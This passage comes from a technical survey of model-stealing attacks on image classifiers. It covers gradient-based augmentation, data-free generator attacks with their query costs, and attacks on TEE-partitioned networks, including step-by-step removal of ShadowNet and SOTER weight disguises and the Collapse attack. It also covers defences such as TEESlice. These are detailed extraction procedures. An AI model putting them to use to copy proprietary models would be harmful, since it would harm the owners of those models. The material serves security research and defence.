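- **Smaller steps.** The attacker splits each step into several and recomputes the gradient after each, so some pixels can end up moving further than others. Only the final image goes to the oracle.
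- **Colour changes.** The attacker shifts a whole colour channel, or the brightness of a grey image, by a random amount, and ignores the gradient.

*PRADA* takes its name from a detector for such attacks, which a later section covers.

### Copying the oracle

Juuti and colleagues measured how well replacements matched the oracle's labels on digits (MNIST) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). Their score averages over classes, so rare signs count as much as common ones. Unless otherwise noted in the table, they chose the learning rate and training length by testing settings on the labelled seeds.

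| Queries | MNIST | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 real images per class, original training settings | 40.0% | 4.8% |
| 10 real images per class | 82.9% | 32.0% |
| 50 real images per class | 93% | 47% |
| 10 per class plus original augmentation, original training settings | 95.1% | 16.9% |
| 10 per class plus random targets and smaller steps | 97.9% | 47.6% |
| 10 per class plus colour changes | not given | 62.5% |

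The last three rows used 102,400 queries on MNIST and about 110,000 on GTSRB. The third used 500 and 2,150.

Better training settings raised the MNIST score from 40.0% to 82.9% with no extra queries. They also account for much of the newer variants' apparent advantage. On GTSRB, tuned training raised the original augmentation's score from 16.9% to 39.6%, and random targets with smaller steps added another 11 points.

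On MNIST, augmentation raised a replacement trained on 100 real images from 82.9% to nearly 98%. But increasing the real images from ten to 50 per class gave two thirds of that gain with 400 more queries, and on GTSRB the same increase helped about as much as the best gradient-based variant. An attacker who can find a few more real images should usually send those first.

On GTSRB, the colour changes beat every gradient-based variant without using the replacement. Juuti and colleagues think this is because photographs of signs vary so much in contrast. Knowing how real inputs vary seems to have helped more than the gradient on GTSRB. On MNIST, where lighting is not an issue, colour changes scored seven points below the original augmentation.

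Papernot and colleagues had reported a much higher accuracy for traffic signs, 71.4%. They used 1,000 seeds, compared with 430 for Juuti and colleagues. Their test was also easier, because GTSRB contains up to 30 photographs of the same physical sign, and photographs of one sign could appear in both the seeds and the test set.

The replacement's architecture matters too. When Juuti and colleagues used a simpler network than the oracle, agreement on MNIST fell, sometimes to below its level before augmentation. A more complex network was almost always fine for copying the oracle, but nearly any mismatch in architecture reduced the transfer of adversarial examples. Papernot and colleagues had called the effect on transfer limited, although their own transfer rates ranged from 43% to 76% across nine architectures in one test.

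### Against real photographs and generators

The fairest comparison is in *HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2021), which gave every attack 50,000 queries and the oracle's own architecture. It compared two kinds of augmentation with Knockoff Nets, which sends real photographs from other collections. The table shows fidelity on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. The "related" photographs come from CIFAR-100 when the oracle classifies CIFAR-10, and from CIFAR-10 when it classifies CIFAR-100.

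| Oracle and its answers | Original augmentation | Random targets | Related photographs | TinyImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, probabilities | 41.2% | 43.6% | 81.4% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-10, labels | 34.9% | 34.5% | 68.0% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-100, probabilities | 16.9% | 19.1% | 54.6% | 64.9% |
| CIFAR-100, labels | 8.9% | 8.3% | 24.7% | 34.6% |

Real photographs did at least 1.8 times as well in every row, even though none came from the oracle's own data. Random targets, which had helped on digits and signs, made almost no difference here.

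Kariyappa and colleagues had found a similar gap in 2020, though the methods they compared used very different numbers of queries. Augmentation started from 100 seeds and ran for six rounds, or 6,400 queries by the doubling rule, while their own attack used 30 million to train a generator. On CIFAR-10, augmentation produced a replacement with 25.1% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for Knockoff Nets and 89.9% for the generator. On photographs of house numbers, augmentation reached 17.2%, well below the 77.7% they got with pure noise. They attribute augmentation's poor results to how closely its queries resemble the seeds. More queries would probably not have closed the gap, because they found that accuracy stopped improving after six rounds. On traffic signs, where augmentation reached 12.8%, there were also fewer than three seeds on average for each of the 43 classes.

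By 2025, some researchers no longer considered the method worth testing as a way to copy a model. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defences, left it out of its tests because of its low accuracy and its origins in adversarial examples. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTracer*, still list it as the standard example of an attack that generates its queries from seed examples. When Oliynyk and colleagues instead mixed altered images with many real photographs, the gains were small.

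Augmentation beat real images in one of Kariyappa and colleagues' tests. Their oracle classified pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, and the only real images they gave Knockoff Nets were handwritten digits. The resulting replacement was 47.3% accurate, while the one trained by augmenting 100 pictures of clothing was 62.7% accurate.

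## How do generator methods extract a model without data, and what do they cost?

In data-free extraction, an attacker with no suitable images trains a generator to turn random numbers into images. The attacker trains the generator alongside the replacement to produce images the replacement still gets wrong.

Generator methods take far more queries than attacks with real photographs. The first ones used 20 to 30 million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier that returned its probabilities. A later method matched one of them with about three million, but attackers still use about eight million when the oracle returns only labels. With a public image generator such as Stable Diffusion, about 200,000 label-only queries give a similar result, although most of that replacement's accuracy comes from the generated images, not the oracle.

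Generators are useful because querying a model with unsuitable images can produce a poor replacement. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) attacked a CIFAR-10 oracle that was 95.5% accurate. Images from the closely related CIFAR-100 produced a replacement with 93.5% accuracy, but the best replacement reached only 66.6% with images of house numbers (SVHN) and 37.2% with handwritten digits. The most valuable models are often trained on data that nobody else has, so an attacker may have no images closer to the training data than the digits were to CIFAR-10. The choice of images matters less for easy tasks. Random noise was enough to train a replacement with over 84% accuracy on house numbers.

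### The two-player loop

Truong and colleagues' attack, known as DFME, and MAZE, the attack by Kariyappa and colleagues, work in nearly the same way. Each iteration has two phases:

1. **Training the generator.** The attacker feeds random numbers z into the generator G and gets a batch of images x = G(z). They run the images through both the oracle O and the replacement R, measure how much the outputs differ, and adjust G's weights to increase the difference.
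2. **Training the replacement.** The attacker generates new images, sends them to the oracle, and adjusts R's weights to reduce the difference.

If L is the loss that measures disagreement, the two phases pull it in opposite directions:

min over R, max over G, of the average of L( O(G(z)), R(G(z)) ).

The design comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to imitate real images while another network learns to detect the fakes. In this attack, the attacker has no real images, and the generated ones only have to be useful for training the replacement. Once the replacement matches the oracle on one kind of image, training pushes the generator towards another kind on which the two models disagree more.

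A generator can search for the replacement's weak points beyond the pool of photographs that limits active learning. It could also produce activations for a shielded segment, an option covered in a later section.

MAZE has a third phase, in which the attacker retrains the replacement on images the oracle has already answered. This uses no further queries and helps the replacement retain what it learned early on. Kariyappa and colleagues found that this retraining raised accuracy by 7.3% on average.

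### Why the generator needs the oracle's gradient

Training the replacement, R, takes one query per image. The oracle's answer does not depend on R's weights, so the attacker can treat it as a fixed target and compute the gradient through R alone.

Training the generator is harder, because a change in G's weights changes the image, and the image affects both networks' outputs. If θ stands for G's weights, the chain rule gives

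∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂x · ∂x/∂θ.

The attacker owns G and can compute ∂x/∂θ by ordinary backpropagation. The other factor has a part for each network:

∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂O · ∂O/∂x + ∂L/∂R · ∂R/∂x.

The attacker can compute everything here except ∂O/∂x, which measures how the oracle's output changes with each pixel. Computing it by backpropagation would require the oracle's weights, which are secret.

### Estimating the gradient with extra queries

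Both attacks estimate the missing gradient by altering an image slightly and querying the oracle again. This is called zeroth-order estimation because it uses only the function's values, not its derivatives.

Let g be the true gradient ∂L/∂x. The attacker picks a random direction u of length 1 and moves the image a small distance ε along it. For small ε,

[L(x + εu) − L(x)] / ε ≈ u · g.

This gives the slope in one direction. Multiplying it by u turns it back into a vector, (u · g)u. In d dimensions, the square of each coordinate of u averages 1/d, and the product of two different coordinates averages zero. The vector (u · g)u therefore averages g/d, and multiplying by d makes the average correct. With m random directions, the estimate is

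ĝ = (1/m) Σ d · [L(x + εuᵢ) − L(x)] / ε · uᵢ.

Suppose an image has two pixels and the true gradient is (3, 4). The direction (1, 0) has a slope of 3 and gives the estimate 2 × 3 × (1, 0) = (6, 0). The direction (0, 1) gives (0, 8). Their average is (3, 4), which is exactly right. (Two random directions would usually not be at right angles, and the average would be less exact.)

Each estimate needs m + 1 queries, one for the original image and one for each of the m altered copies. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a full set of directions would take 3,073 queries per image. Kariyappa and colleagues used ten directions, and Truong and colleagues used one. Estimating the gradient for the generator's weights directly would take far more queries, because there are millions of weights.

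A gradient estimate from one direction is very poor. In 3,072 dimensions, the cosine of its angle to the true gradient is typically about 0.02, where 1 is perfect and 0 is a right angle. The estimate still works because it always points at least slightly in the direction of the true gradient. When Truong and colleagues reversed the estimate at random half the time, the replacement never exceeded 20% accuracy.

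### What one iteration costs

Let B be the batch size, N_G the number of generator updates per iteration and N_C the number of replacement updates. An iteration then costs

B(N_G(m + 1) + N_C) queries.

*MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) uses this formula to compare the two attacks with a third, which gets exact gradients from the oracle. It sets B = 256, N_G = 1 and N_C = 5.

| Attack | Queries for the generator | Queries for the replacement | Total |
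|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients | 256 | 1,280 | 1,536 |
| DFME, m = 1 | 512 | 1,280 | 1,792 |
| MAZE, m = 10 | 2,816 | 1,280 | 4,096 |

Kariyappa and colleagues used a batch size of 128, which halves MAZE's total to 2,048 queries per iteration. At either batch size, MAZE uses more than two thirds of its queries to train the generator. DFME's query budget of 20 million is enough for about 11,200 iterations.

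The exact gradients come from oracles that explain their predictions. Some services return the derivative of each class probability with respect to each pixel, to show users which parts of an image mattered, and this is the missing ∂O/∂x. Such explanations save only a seventh of DFME's queries per iteration, but they also make every generator update more accurate. On CIFAR-10, Miura and colleagues compared the resulting accuracy with that of DFME:

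| Queries | DFME | With exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 33.6% | 72.1% |
| 10 million | 74.5% | 90.4% |
| 20 million | 80.6% | 92.3% |

The gap at 20 million queries probably overstates the benefit, because Truong and colleagues reported 88.1% for DFME with the same budget. Exact gradients improve on that figure by 4.2 points. Kariyappa and colleagues ran a similar test on MAZE and found an average gain of 3.8% at reduced budgets and almost none at 30 million queries. Poor gradients therefore seem to slow the attack more than they limit its final accuracy.

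### What DFME and MAZE achieved

DFME used 20 million queries to train a CIFAR-10 replacement with 88.1% accuracy, compared with the oracle's 95.5%. Another ten million queries raised the replacement's accuracy to only 89.9%. MAZE reached the same accuracy with 30 million queries, although its oracle was less accurate, at 92.3%. House numbers were much easier, and DFME reached 95.2% on them with two million queries, one percentage point below the oracle.

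At SOTER's speed on VGG19, 20 million queries would take more than ten days. *DisGUIDE* (Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues, 2023) puts the price at up to $100,000 on an online service that charges per query, and notes that this "defeats the purpose of model stealing".

MAZE measures disagreement between the replacement and the oracle with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Its gradient shrinks as the replacement gets closer to the oracle, which leaves the generator with little to learn from. DFME instead adds up the absolute differences between the two networks' logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Switching DFME to the KL divergence cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 76.7%. Exact gradients did not fix this in Miura and colleagues' tests, where both attacks reached only 72.1% with the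 KL divergence.

The oracle returns probabilities, so the attacker has to recover the logits. They take the logarithm of each probability and subtract the average logarithm. If the logits are 2, 0 and −2, the oracle returns probabilities of about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, whose logarithms are about −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14. Subtracting their average, −2.14, gives the original logits. The method relies on the true logits averaging about zero, which they did in all three networks that Truong and colleagues checked. Without the subtraction, DFME's accuracy fell to 73.2%.

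The two papers report different results on how many directions to use. Kariyappa and colleagues got worse results on CIFAR-10 with fewer than ten. Truong and colleagues reached 85% accuracy after about ten million queries with either one or three directions, but needed 20 million with ten. They also tried to reproduce MAZE without access to its code and reached only 45.6%. The loss function may explain part of the low accuracy, but DFME did far better with the same loss, so something else must have differed too.

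The published budgets also leave out some queries. Truong and colleagues did not count the queries they used to tune the attack's settings, and they warn that accuracy can be sensitive to these settings. Miura and colleagues found that some runs failed to train, and they restarted any run still below 40% accuracy after ten million queries. An attacker would use queries on failed runs too.

### When the oracle returns only a label

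Neither attack works well against an oracle that returns only its top label. Moving an image by 0.001 almost never changes the label, so the estimate contains almost no information about the oracle.

An earlier label-only method, ZSDB3KD, got around this by measuring how far each image was from the oracle's decision boundaries. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022) reports that ZSDB3KD needed four billion queries and reached 50.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. At SOTER's speed, four billion queries would take more than five years.

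Sanyal and colleagues' own method, DFMS, trains the generator without querying the oracle. The attacker uses the replacement's gradients in place of the oracle's, assuming that the two networks become more alike as training goes on. The attacker also trains the generator towards two other goals instead of disagreement between the networks.

One goal is for the images to resemble a reference set. The attacker can make this set without any photographs, and Sanyal and colleagues drew 50,000 pictures of random triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles. The other goal is an even spread over the classes. The attacker averages the replacement's probabilities over a batch, which gives αⱼ for each class j, and trains the generator to minimise

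Σ αⱼ log αⱼ.

This sum is lowest when every class has the same average probability. Balance is especially important when the oracle returns labels, because a replacement learns almost nothing about a class that the oracle never returns, as in Pal and colleagues' test with random noise. In DFMS, the balancing term raised accuracy by about six points.

DFMS reached 84.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with about eight million queries, not far below DFME's result, which used probabilities and 20 million queries. On CIFAR-100, DFMS reached only 43.6%, compared with 78.5% for the oracle.

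### Training two replacements

DisGUIDE returns to searching for disagreement, but without estimating the oracle's gradient. The attacker trains two replacements on the same images and answers, starting from different random weights, and trains the generator to make images on which the two replacements differ.

If one replacement labels an image "cat" and the other labels it "dog", at least one must disagree with the oracle, and training on the oracle's answer will correct it. Because the attacker owns both replacements, the attacker can compute the generator's gradient exactly, without queries. Rosenthal and colleagues alternate one generator update with one replacement update, so each iteration uses 256 queries, compared with 1,792 for DFME.

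The method can miss images on which both replacements make the same mistake. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that training could in theory get stuck when the two agree on wrong answers, though this never happened in their experiments.

When the oracle returned probabilities, DisGUIDE matched DFME's 88.1% after an average of 3.13 million queries and reached 94.0% after 20 million. When the oracle returned only labels, it reached 87.9% after eight million. The second replacement helped mainly by guiding the generator, since after training on probabilities, the two replacements voting together scored 94.02% and a single one averaged 93.95%. DisGUIDE also retrains on stored answers, as MAZE does, and uses DFMS's balancing term, so the reduction in queries compared with DFME does not all come from the new loss.

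A follow-up by some of the same researchers, Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *CaBaGE*, made three changes:

- **Eight generators.** Each one makes an eighth of every batch, so a single generator stuck on one kind of image does less harm.
- **Balanced storage.** The attacker retrains on equal numbers of stored images from each class and tends to keep the ones the replacements find hardest.
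- **Selection before querying.** The attacker generates 1,000 images and sends only 250, chosen for disagreement between the replacements and for balance across the classes.

CaBaGE reached 89.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with eight million label-only queries. It matched DisGUIDE's accuracy after 6.3 million, 21% fewer than DisGUIDE used. The reduction was much larger on CIFAR-100 when the target model returned probabilities, where CaBaGE needed 2.4 million queries to match the accuracy DisGUIDE reached with ten million.

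The third change uses active learning to select queries from a generated pool, and its effect was mixed. Rosenthal and colleagues added the changes one at a time in 13 tests with smaller budgets. The first two together improved on DisGUIDE by a statistically significant margin in eight tests, and adding selection raised this to ten. But selection lowered accuracy by about two points on both CIFAR-10 oracles.

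### A budget that was 162 times too small

None of these methods does well on CIFAR-10 with a few hundred thousand label-only queries, although *IDEAL* (Zhang, Chen and Lyu, 2022) seemed to show otherwise, reporting 68.8% accuracy with 250,000 queries. Its generator learns from a single replacement to produce images that the replacement classifies confidently, and the attacker sends each image to the oracle once.

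CaBaGE found that IDEAL's published code also sent the oracle many altered versions of each image and counted them all as one query. On CIFAR-10, this made the true budget 162 times larger, or about 40 million queries. When CaBaGE reran IDEAL without the extra versions, it reached 20.4% accuracy with 250,000 queries, compared with 18.1% for DisGUIDE and 26.0% for CaBaGE with the same budget. Guessing would give 10%.

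IDEAL does better on simple tasks. With 25,000 queries, the corrected version reached 86.4% on one handwritten-digit oracle, although CaBaGE reached 94.5%.

### Borrowing a pretrained generator

All the generators so far start from random weights, so the attacker uses many queries on images that are little better than noise. In *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead used Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce an image that follows a written description.

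The attack on CIFAR-10 goes as follows:

1. The attacker asks Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a" followed by each class name, makes 200,000 images and shrinks them to CIFAR-10's size.
2. They train the replacement on these images, using the class named in each prompt as the label. This takes no queries.
3. They send some of the images to the oracle, once each, and continue training on the labels it returns.

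The replacement was 84.22% accurate after 10,000 queries and 87.8% after 200,000, compared with about 94% for the oracle.

| Method | Oracle returns | Queries | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE | Probabilities | 30 million | 89.9% |
| DFME | Probabilities | 20 million | 88.1% |
| DisGUIDE | Probabilities | 3.1 million | 88.1% |
| DisGUIDE | Probabilities | 20 million | 94.0% |
| CaBaGE | Probabilities | 20 million | 94.4% |
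| DFMS | Label | about 8 million | 84.5% |
| DisGUIDE | Label | 8 million | 87.9% |
| CaBaGE | Label | 8 million | 89.3% |
| Stable Diffusion | Label | 10,000 | 84.2% |
| Stable Diffusion | Label | 200,000 | 87.8% |

Stable Diffusion roughly matched DisGUIDE's label-only accuracy with a fortieth of the queries. At SOTER's speed, this cuts the time from about four days to two and a half hours.

However, the replacement was already 80.6% accurate before the attacker sent any queries, so 200,000 queries added only about seven points. It started as a classifier for the same ten classes, trained independently of the oracle, so its high starting accuracy is weak evidence of fidelity, particularly on the images the oracle gets wrong.

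The first stage of training matters a great deal when the query budget is small. In a test with 5,000 queries, omitting it lowered accuracy from 81.8% to 47.9%. Elsewhere, Shi and colleagues report 87% for the same budget, which is hard to reconcile with 84.22% for twice as many queries. On CIFAR-100 the oracle contributed more, raising accuracy from 45.5% to 60.5% after 150,000 queries.

Shi and colleagues also gave the older methods 5,000 queries, and those methods all scored between 10% and 13%. That comparison is not very informative, because 5,000 queries are enough for fewer than three iterations of DFME.

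### Is it still data-free?

Shi and colleagues call their method data-free because the attacker needs no real images, but the attacker relies on a generator that somebody else trained on a huge collection of real images. Truong and colleagues meant a stricter condition, in which the attacker knows nothing about the distribution of the oracle's training data. Shi and colleagues' method does not meet this condition, because an attacker who asks the generator for photographs of cats and ships already knows a good deal about that distribution.

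Earlier work had already tested generator methods with some real images. Sanyal and colleagues also ran DFMS with photographs from 40 CIFAR-100 classes that do not overlap with CIFAR-10, instead of drawn shapes, and accuracy rose from 84.5% to 92.1%. They still called this data-free because the photographs were unrelated to the oracle's task. MAZE improved too when Kariyappa and colleagues gave the attacker 100 of the oracle's training images, and needed between two and 24 times fewer queries. Even a little information about what real images look like can replace millions of queries, and Stable Diffusion provides a lot of it.

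Knowing the class names gives an attacker little advantage in practice, because the names often appear on the screen, as in the Android apps described earlier. Few real attackers would know as little as CaBaGE's label-only attacker, who does not know how many classes there are.

It matters more whether the public generator can make images like the ones the oracle was trained on. Shi and colleagues tested ordinary photographs of animals, vehicles, fruit and the like, which Stable Diffusion can draw well. It might not draw a company's private medical scans or pictures of production-line faults as well, and researchers developed data-free extraction for these cases. The diffusion attack's query budget is more fairly compared with those of attacks that use a pool of related photographs. The eight million queries used by DisGUIDE and CaBaGE are a better guide to how many a label-only attack needs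 when the attacker has neither data nor a generator trained on it.

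## How well do replacements do when a partly shielded network gets only natural inputs?

An attacker who can copy a network's exposed layers needs few queries to replace the hidden ones. Zhang and colleagues tested attackers who saw only labels and could query less than 1% as many inputs as the owner had used for training. The attackers' replacements for networks protected by SOTER averaged 73% accuracy, compared with 84% for networks with no protection and 24% for networks entirely inside the TEE.

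The attackers had the same query budget in all these tests, so nearly all of the difference between 24% and 73% comes from the weights they copied. The benchmark therefore measures the value of a good starting point much more than the value of good queries.

### Starting from a public model

Companies often build a model by downloading a public one, trained on something like ImageNet, and continuing its training on their own data. This second stage is called fine-tuning. The attacker can usually download the same public model, and Zhang and colleagues' attack relies on this:

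1. The attacker works out the network's architecture from the exposed layers and the outputs.
2. They download a public model with the same or an equivalent architecture.
3. They copy the exposed weights from the device into the matching places. The layers that correspond to the hidden ones keep their public weights.
4. They send natural inputs to the device, record the labels and train the replacement on them.

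F and B come from the device, and the stand-in for S comes from the public model. This stand-in is often a good first guess because fine-tuning tends to change weights only a little.

The attacker queries at level (a), sending a natural input and getting back a label. Zhang and colleagues used the published Knockoff Nets code for the last step. The few hundred queries allowed for CIFAR-10 would take less than 23 seconds at SOTER's speed on VGG19.

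The two baselines are the extremes of no shielding and full shielding. With no shielding, the attacker copies the whole model. With full shielding, the attacker can't copy any weights from the device, but still starts from the public model and trains on labels.

### Five ways to divide a network

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 15 designs published between 2018 and 2023. They excluded five, for reasons such as not trying to prevent model stealing, and sorted the other ten into five groups by what the designs shield. They then attacked one design from each group, using settings from the original papers.

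The main tests used three image classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG16) and four datasets. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 (another set of animals and vehicles in ten classes) and UTKFace (face photographs that the classifiers sorted into four racial categories). The table shows the replacement's accuracy for three of the 12 combinations of classifier and dataset. The last column gives the ratio of the replacement's accuracy to the result for full shielding, averaged over all 12. TEESlice is Zhang and colleagues' own design.

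| Design | What the TEE holds | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | AlexNet, STL-10 | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | Nothing | 95.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% | 4.28 |
| ShadowNet | ReLU layers, with the convolutions outside in disguise | 91.6% | 78.5% | 36.0% | 4.28 |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 93.9% | 78.0% | 69.1% | 4.03 |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 87.6% | 70.1% | 75.2% | 3.92 |
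| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights, and ReLU layers | 89.9% | 74.8% | 73.7% | 3.91 |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers, with the rest scaled by secret numbers | 92.6% | 79.3% | 37.6% | 3.76 |
| TEESlice | Small private add-ons, and ReLU layers | 31.4% | 10.9% | 24.2% | 1.23 |
| Full shielding | Everything | 19.9% | 15.4% | 15.3% | 1.00 |

The paper's running text gives slightly different averages, such as 4.24 and 4.26 for no shield. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an extended version with more experiments, reports 3.85 to 4.56 for the five older designs and 4.57 for no shield.

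SOTER did best of the five older designs, but not by much. In 10 of the 12 combinations, the attacker reached at least 84% of the accuracy they would have had with no shield. Further tests gave a similar result on VGG19, the network in SOTER's timing figures, where the replacement was 87.3% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.6% with no shield and 10.9% with full shielding.

The two exceptions were both on AlexNet, where the attacker reached 37.6% on STL-10 and 58.9% on UTKFace. SOTER picks layers at random and AlexNet has few layers, so SOTER may have hidden the layers that mattered by chance. But ShadowNet, which does not pick at random, had almost the same result on STL-10, so the cause may be the AlexNet model trained on STL-10 or how it was trained.

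With so few labels, a replacement can also fail to train. On ResNet-34 with CIFAR-10, the replacement for a network under the Magnitude defence reached only 14.3%, barely above the 12.1% for full shielding. With the same architecture and defence on CIFAR-100, it reached 74.7%. An owner who tested only the first case would have concluded that hiding 1% of the weights was enough.

### Copying the oracle's mistakes

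Copied weights seem to give the replacement some of the oracle's errors as well as its skill. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18 replacement for a SOTER network was right on 79.3% of test images and agreed with the oracle on 86.9%. Both models can be right on at most 79.3% of images, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 7.6%. The oracle was wrong on about 20% of images, so the replacement repeated at least 38% of the oracle's mistakes.

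By comparison, the replacement that Oliynyk and colleagues trained on 45,000 labels repeated only 21% of its oracle's mistakes, although that was on CIFAR-10. The 38% is approximate. A copy of an unshielded network should agree with the oracle every time, but Zhang and colleagues report 95.4% agreement for this one.

The replacements were also very good for making adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues changed pixels by at most 0.03, a tenth of what Papernot and colleagues allowed in their main test on digits. In 18 of the 20 pairings of five architectures with four datasets, the examples made with SOTER replacements fooled the oracle at least 97% of the time. With full shielding, the rate was between 4% and 27%. The exposed weights therefore help an attacker fool the oracle even more than they help an attacker copy it.

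### How much do the queries contribute?

The benchmark uses only one rule for selecting inputs, so it doesn't show which inputs an attacker should send. It also doesn't show how a SOTER replacement improves with more queries, because Zhang and colleagues varied the query budget, from 50 to 30,000, only against TEESlice and full shielding.

The attackers also don't inject activations or train on the ones that pass between the TEE and the GPU. An attacker at level (b) who could read these activations in the clear would get much more information from each photograph than a single label. The results for SOTER are therefore closer to the least than the most that someone who controls the device could achieve.

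The ratios in the table's last column also need some care, because they depend on a baseline that looks weak. With full shielding, the attacker had a pretrained ResNet-18 and a few hundred CIFAR-10 labels but reached only 19.9%. Two attacks described earlier passed 80% on the same dataset without any weights from the oracle. Jagielski and colleagues did so with 250 answers, although these included scores, and Shi and colleagues did so before sending any queries.

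If an attacker could reach 80% against full shielding, SOTER's 92.6% would be only about 1.2 times as high. Partial shielding would still leak a lot, but a good label-only attacker could get much of that information anyway.

A stronger public model has the same effect. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, fine-tuned a public vision transformer (an image model) on at most 1% of CIFAR-100's training data. It reached 68.4% accuracy without any weights from the device, compared with 15.4% for Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18 on the same dataset. The unprotected model reached 90.4%, so accuracy with no shield was 1.3 times accuracy with full shielding, compared with 5.3 times in the older test.

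UTKFace lowers the average ratio for a different reason. It has only four categories, so the attacker scored 45% to 49% even under full shielding, and a perfect copy could score only about twice that.

### Removing a disguise from exposed weights

SOTER and ShadowNet both disguise the weights they send to the GPU, and the public model helps the attacker remove both disguises.

ShadowNet works on filters, the blocks of weights that each produce one channel of a convolution's output. It adds a random mask to each filter, puts the masks among the filters and shuffles them all together. The GPU needs the masks because it applies them to the input, and the TEE then subtracts the result. The scheme is weak because the GPU therefore holds both the masked filters and the masks. If a filter is (0.02, −0.01) and its mask is (3, −2), the GPU holds (3.02, −2.01) and (3, −2), and subtracting the second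 from the first gives the filter.

The attacker does not know which two belong together, so they take the difference of every pair. Because the masks are much larger than the weights, a difference with small values shows that a mask has cancelled out. The attacker then puts each recovered filter in the position of the most similar filter in the public model. Zhang and colleagues placed more than 95% of the filters correctly this way, without any queries.

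SOTER's secret multipliers are an even simpler disguise. Multiplying a column of weights by a positive number changes its length but not its direction. Fine-tuning usually leaves the true column's length and direction close to those in the public model, so an attacker can approximately recover the column by rescaling the disguised one to the public column's length. Suppose the true column is (3, 4) and the secret number is 0.5, so the GPU receives (1.5, 2), which has length 2.5. If the matching public column is (2.9, 4.1), its length is about 5.02. The attacker multiplies the disguised column by 5.02/2.5 and gets about (3.01, 4.02).

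Zhou and colleagues use this step as part of a general attack, which they call Collapse. It applies to designs that keep only light operations in the TEE and send all the large weight matrices out in disguise, so these networks have no fully hidden segment. They show that the disguises in seven published designs, including SOTER's and Magnitude's, are all special cases of

W̃ = (W + S + L) D Π,

where W is the true weight matrix and W̃ is what the GPU sees. S changes a small fraction of the entries, L adds a mask built from only a few directions, D rescales the columns and Π shuffles them. The TEE can undo each of these cheaply, which is why designers chose them.

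Many of these designs change the secret values every so often to stop attackers from studying one disguise for long. Collapse takes advantage of this:

1. The attacker records at least four disguised versions of the same matrix and finds out which columns correspond.
2. They compare the versions to work out L, and subtract it.
3. They match the columns to the public model's by direction, correct their lengths and put public weights where S seems to have changed an entry. Finally, they train the replacement on labels for at most 1% as many examples as the original training set.

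Only the last step needs labels from the oracle. Changing the secrets more often just gives the attacker more versions to compare.

Zhou and colleagues tested five published disguises and the general formula on four transformers, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. The tasks were CIFAR-100 and three kinds of text classification. They did not test SOTER, but one of the five disguises, TSQP, also relies on scaling. The table gives average accuracy for the unprotected model and for three starting points with the same limit on labels.

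| Starting point | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Disguised weights, used as they are | 40% to 41% |
| Public model | 62.5% |
| Weights recovered with Collapse | 90.0% to 90.6% |
| Unprotected model | 91.1% |

Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of under a point mean little, but the gaps between the first three rows are far too large to be luck. Those gaps also show that starting from bad weights can be worse than starting from scratch, since attackers who trained directly on the disguised weights would have done better to ignore the device's weights.

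A limit of 1% allows about 670 queries for the film-review task, which has 67,000 examples, and about 3,900 for the largest text task, which has 393,000. In a closer check on the largest task, Collapse recovered the column order and the masks almost perfectly before the final training began, so training on the labels had little left to correct.

Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger disguise, which mixes columns and rows so that no exposed column keeps its original direction. Collapse averaged 62.2% against this disguise, about the same as against full shielding. But they had not adapted the attack to the new disguise, and they do not claim it is secure in general.

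### Leaving less to copy

Zhang and colleagues found that hiding more layers works poorly because the TEE ends up doing most of the network's arithmetic. They raised the share of the network inside the TEE until the attacker did no better than against full shielding. When they hid intermediate layers at random, as SOTER does, the TEE had to do 95% of the arithmetic on average, and all of it in ten of the 12 combinations. Of the older approaches, hiding the last layers required the least arithmetic in the TEE, at 82%.

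They blame the order in which owners fine-tune and divide the model. If an owner fine-tunes a public model before dividing it, the private data has already changed every layer, so whichever layers go to the GPU carry some of what the model learned.

TEESlice reverses the order. The owner takes a public model, ResNet-18 in these tests, as a fixed backbone and never trains it on private data. The owner then attaches small extra layers called slices, each about 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it works alongside. Each slice takes the output of one backbone layer and feeds into a later one. The owner trains only the slices and, for each slice, a number α that sets how much it contributes.

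At first there are too many slices to fit in the TEE. The owner removes those with the smallest α, retrains the rest and repeats this for as long as the accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's. The remaining slices run in the TEE along with the backbone's ReLU layers, and the rest of the backbone runs on the GPU. (TEESlice also masks and checks the traffic across the boundary, which a later section covers.)

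An attacker who copies everything on the GPU gets a public model they could have downloaded. All the private training is in the slices, so step 3 of the attack gains them nothing. The TEE does only about 5% of the arithmetic, and the network ran 18 times faster on average than when it ran entirely inside the TEE.

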